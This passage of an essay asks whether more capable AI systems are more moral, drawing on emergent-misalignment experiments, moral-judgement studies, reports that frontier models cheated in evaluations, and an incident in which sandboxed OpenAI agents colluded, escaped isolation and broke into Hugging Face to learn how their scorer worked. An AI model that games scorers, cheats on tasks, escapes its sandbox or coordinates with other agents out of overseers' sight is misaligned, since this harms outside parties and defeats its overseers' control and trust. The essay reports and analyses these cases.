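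The effect is surprisingly easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on bad code and trained it on about 120 examples of good code, which reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. Training it on good health advice instead reduced them to 0.5 per cent. On a wider set of tests, some of the bad behaviour stayed slightly above its original level, and they warn that other kinds of misalignment may be much harder to remove.

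### Two readings

These experiments can be read as showing that ability and malice can coexist in one system. Dung argued from reinforcement learning that engineers can train a system to be good at pursuing almost any goal, and here a little training gave fluent, knowledgeable models a hostile character. Researchers can also increase or reduce the hostility by adding or subtracting a direction, which is similar to the minus sign in Armstrong's anti-agent.

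However, most of this evidence consists of answers to 44 test questions, and a model can write like a villain without having a settled aim of hurting anyone. A test comparable to the sadists' dull work on the Latin text would measure whether a misaligned model gave up something it was pursuing just to make someone suffer.

On the other reading, the experiments show that aims do not vary freely in practice. The researchers tried to change one narrow habit and changed the model's whole character. If systems that learn from human writing acquire their aims in groups, an engineer may be unable to build one that sabotages code but is otherwise considerate. Some combinations would then be much more likely than others, though this would not refute Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is about what is possible.

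I think both readings are largely right, and they are compatible. The bundles link bad habits to other bad habits, but they would have to link intelligence to kindness to support Railton's suggestion that moral learning and other learning have a common root. The security course is evidence against the link between error and malice that Socrates would have expected and that the experiments with wrong answers seem at first to show. The model in that course learned to write equally faulty code but mostly stayed polite. Bad habits also don't always appear together. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, yet none of their answers on the main test counted as misaligned.

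We can't learn from either reading what reason requires. These systems do not have perfect foresight, and they got their aims from human writing and from their training. A Kantian can say that a model that recommends bank robbery has not reasoned well, as she would say of a person who recommended it. The experiments are evidence about what engineers can build, and they show that a system can stop behaving well and still write fluently.

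### What people expect of clever machines

Many people seem to assume that a more intelligent machine will also be more moral. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett tested this in nine studies with 3,895 participants. In some of the studies, participants read about a man or an AI that experts had found to be either extremely intelligent or not intelligent at all. They rated both the man and the AI as more moral when described as intelligent.

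This might be reasonable if participants only meant that an intelligent agent understands morality better. So in later studies Myers and Everett told participants to treat intelligence purely as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, which is close to Bostrom's definition. They asked separately about moral competence, such as knowing why people call certain acts wrong, and moral motivation, such as caring about avoiding harm. Participants expected greater intelligence to improve both, though it would improve competence more. When they imagined a sudden leap in intelligence, the improvement they expected in motivation was about twice as large for the AI as for Tom.

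People were not entirely reassured, since they did not think greater intelligence made OmegaAI less dangerous. They may have reasoned that a powerful, well-meaning machine can still do a lot of damage.

Myers and Everett say that people may be roughly right about today's AI systems, but for the wrong reason. More capable systems do tend to agree more closely with human moral intuitions, but largely because developers have worked hard to make them do so. A test by Wang and colleagues complicates this slightly. They found that a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had never had safety training was not hostile in general, though it gave some dreadful answers, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. It had still been trained to be helpful, so the test does not show how an intelligent system would behave if developers had not shaped its aims.

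### Do more capable models judge better?

Studies of moral judgement have mixed results. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which larger models matched people's moral and political values more closely. It also cites research in which models endorsed a principle in the abstract but then judged particular cases differently, as people also do.

*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tests how nine models respond to misleading pressure, such as a user's hint at the wrong answer. More capable models gave in less on factual questions (a correlation of −0.78 between capability and giving in), but there was almost no correlation on moral questions (+0.03). When models had first answered correctly, pressure misled them about 37 per cent of the time on moral questions and 32 per cent on factual ones.

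If that is right, a model can become harder to fool about facts without becoming harder to talk out of a moral judgement. However, only nine models were tested, and they initially got only about half of the moral questions right, which is no better than guessing. A lucky guess might be easy to dislodge. But even the models that were very confident in their moral answers gave them up more readily than their factual answers.

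*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) grades thirteen models' moral explanations on psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale, which runs from fear of punishment up to general principles. None of eight measures of the models' command of language reliably predicted their grades. But the measures included some, such as sentence length, that are not very good signs of wisdom. With eight measures and only thirteen models, the analysis could also easily have missed a real connection.

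### Do they behave better?

A model that judges well may still behave badly. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model sometimes tried to cheat in AISI's cybersecurity tests, although nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates for five models, from 7.8 per cent of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher, because AISI's automated monitor could have missed some cases.

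AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how much it cheats. It concluded that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, not only on its capability. When AISI asked the models about what they had done, they said it was wrong less than half the time.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine AI agents difficult tasks of many kinds, from mathematics to creative writing, each with an opportunity to cheat. Overall cheating scores ranged from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok 4.7. Earlier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less on matched tasks, even when they found the opportunity. On this test, then, honesty has not improved with ability. How much an agent cheated on one kind of task was also a poor guide to how much it cheated on another. Claude Fable 5.1 had a cheating score of 100 per cent on office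 work and 2 per cent on board games.

In one task, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its skill. After seven of its designs failed the tests, it found where a colleague's designs were. According to a summary of its reasoning, using them would misrepresent its abilities and it should not look at them, but in its next action it opened the file containing them.

This is a strong example for externalists about moral judgement, though internalists can still say that the system's wish to finish the task was stronger, or that its judgement was not sincere. As with the psychopaths who answered questions about trolleys, we cannot tell from the words alone which explanation is right. But the example does show that a system can produce the right moral conclusion without acting on it, so its moral judgements are a poor test of how it will act.

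### The break-in at Hugging Face

None of this cheating requires a wish to hurt people, and as far as anyone can tell, the most serious incident of 2026 didn't involve one either. In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Some of the agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

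About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them joined the attack. METR (2026) concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that graded the agents' work. The agents wanted to use this knowledge to get the scorer to accept answers they had obtained by cheating. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports in a summary of the findings that this was the most common reason the agents gave in their written reasoning. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or passwords and equipment that the group could use. Agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

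We can apply the same test here as at the railway station. If OpenAI had given the agents a full description of the scorer, most of them would have had no reason to attack anyone. The break-in was therefore a means to an end, and any trouble it caused Hugging Face was at most a side effect. The agents were fairly considerate towards one another. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for what they called the collective, but that group did not include Hugging Face.

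This account of the agents' motives depends partly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out that the investigators relied heavily on it to read through the records. They did not notice it lying but were not confident that they would have caught it. Greenblatt estimates that it was responsible for only about 5 per cent of the activity, most of which came from an unreleased OpenAI model. Inferring motives from written reasoning is also risky, since AISI found that models often cheat without mentioning it there. Still, the desire for a better score explains what the agents did, including why they spent so much effort on the scorer, which a hatred of Hugging Face would not explain.

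Later accounts describe the harm as instrumental. OpenAI calls the agents' actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the tests, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, updated in September, blames models that resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Fortune, describes an analysis by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors. They found that an agent that could not solve a task got the same failing grade whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. If such an agent cared only about its grade, it therefore had no reason to avoid cheating.

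Better foresight might have prevented the break-in. Greenblatt says the agents were wrong to fear that the scorer would fail them if they had obviously cheated. If they had known exactly what grade each answer would get, they would not have needed to break into a company to find out. But they would presumably have kept cheating, and with perfect foresight they would also have known if breaking into Hugging Face's computers was the only way to get a better grade.
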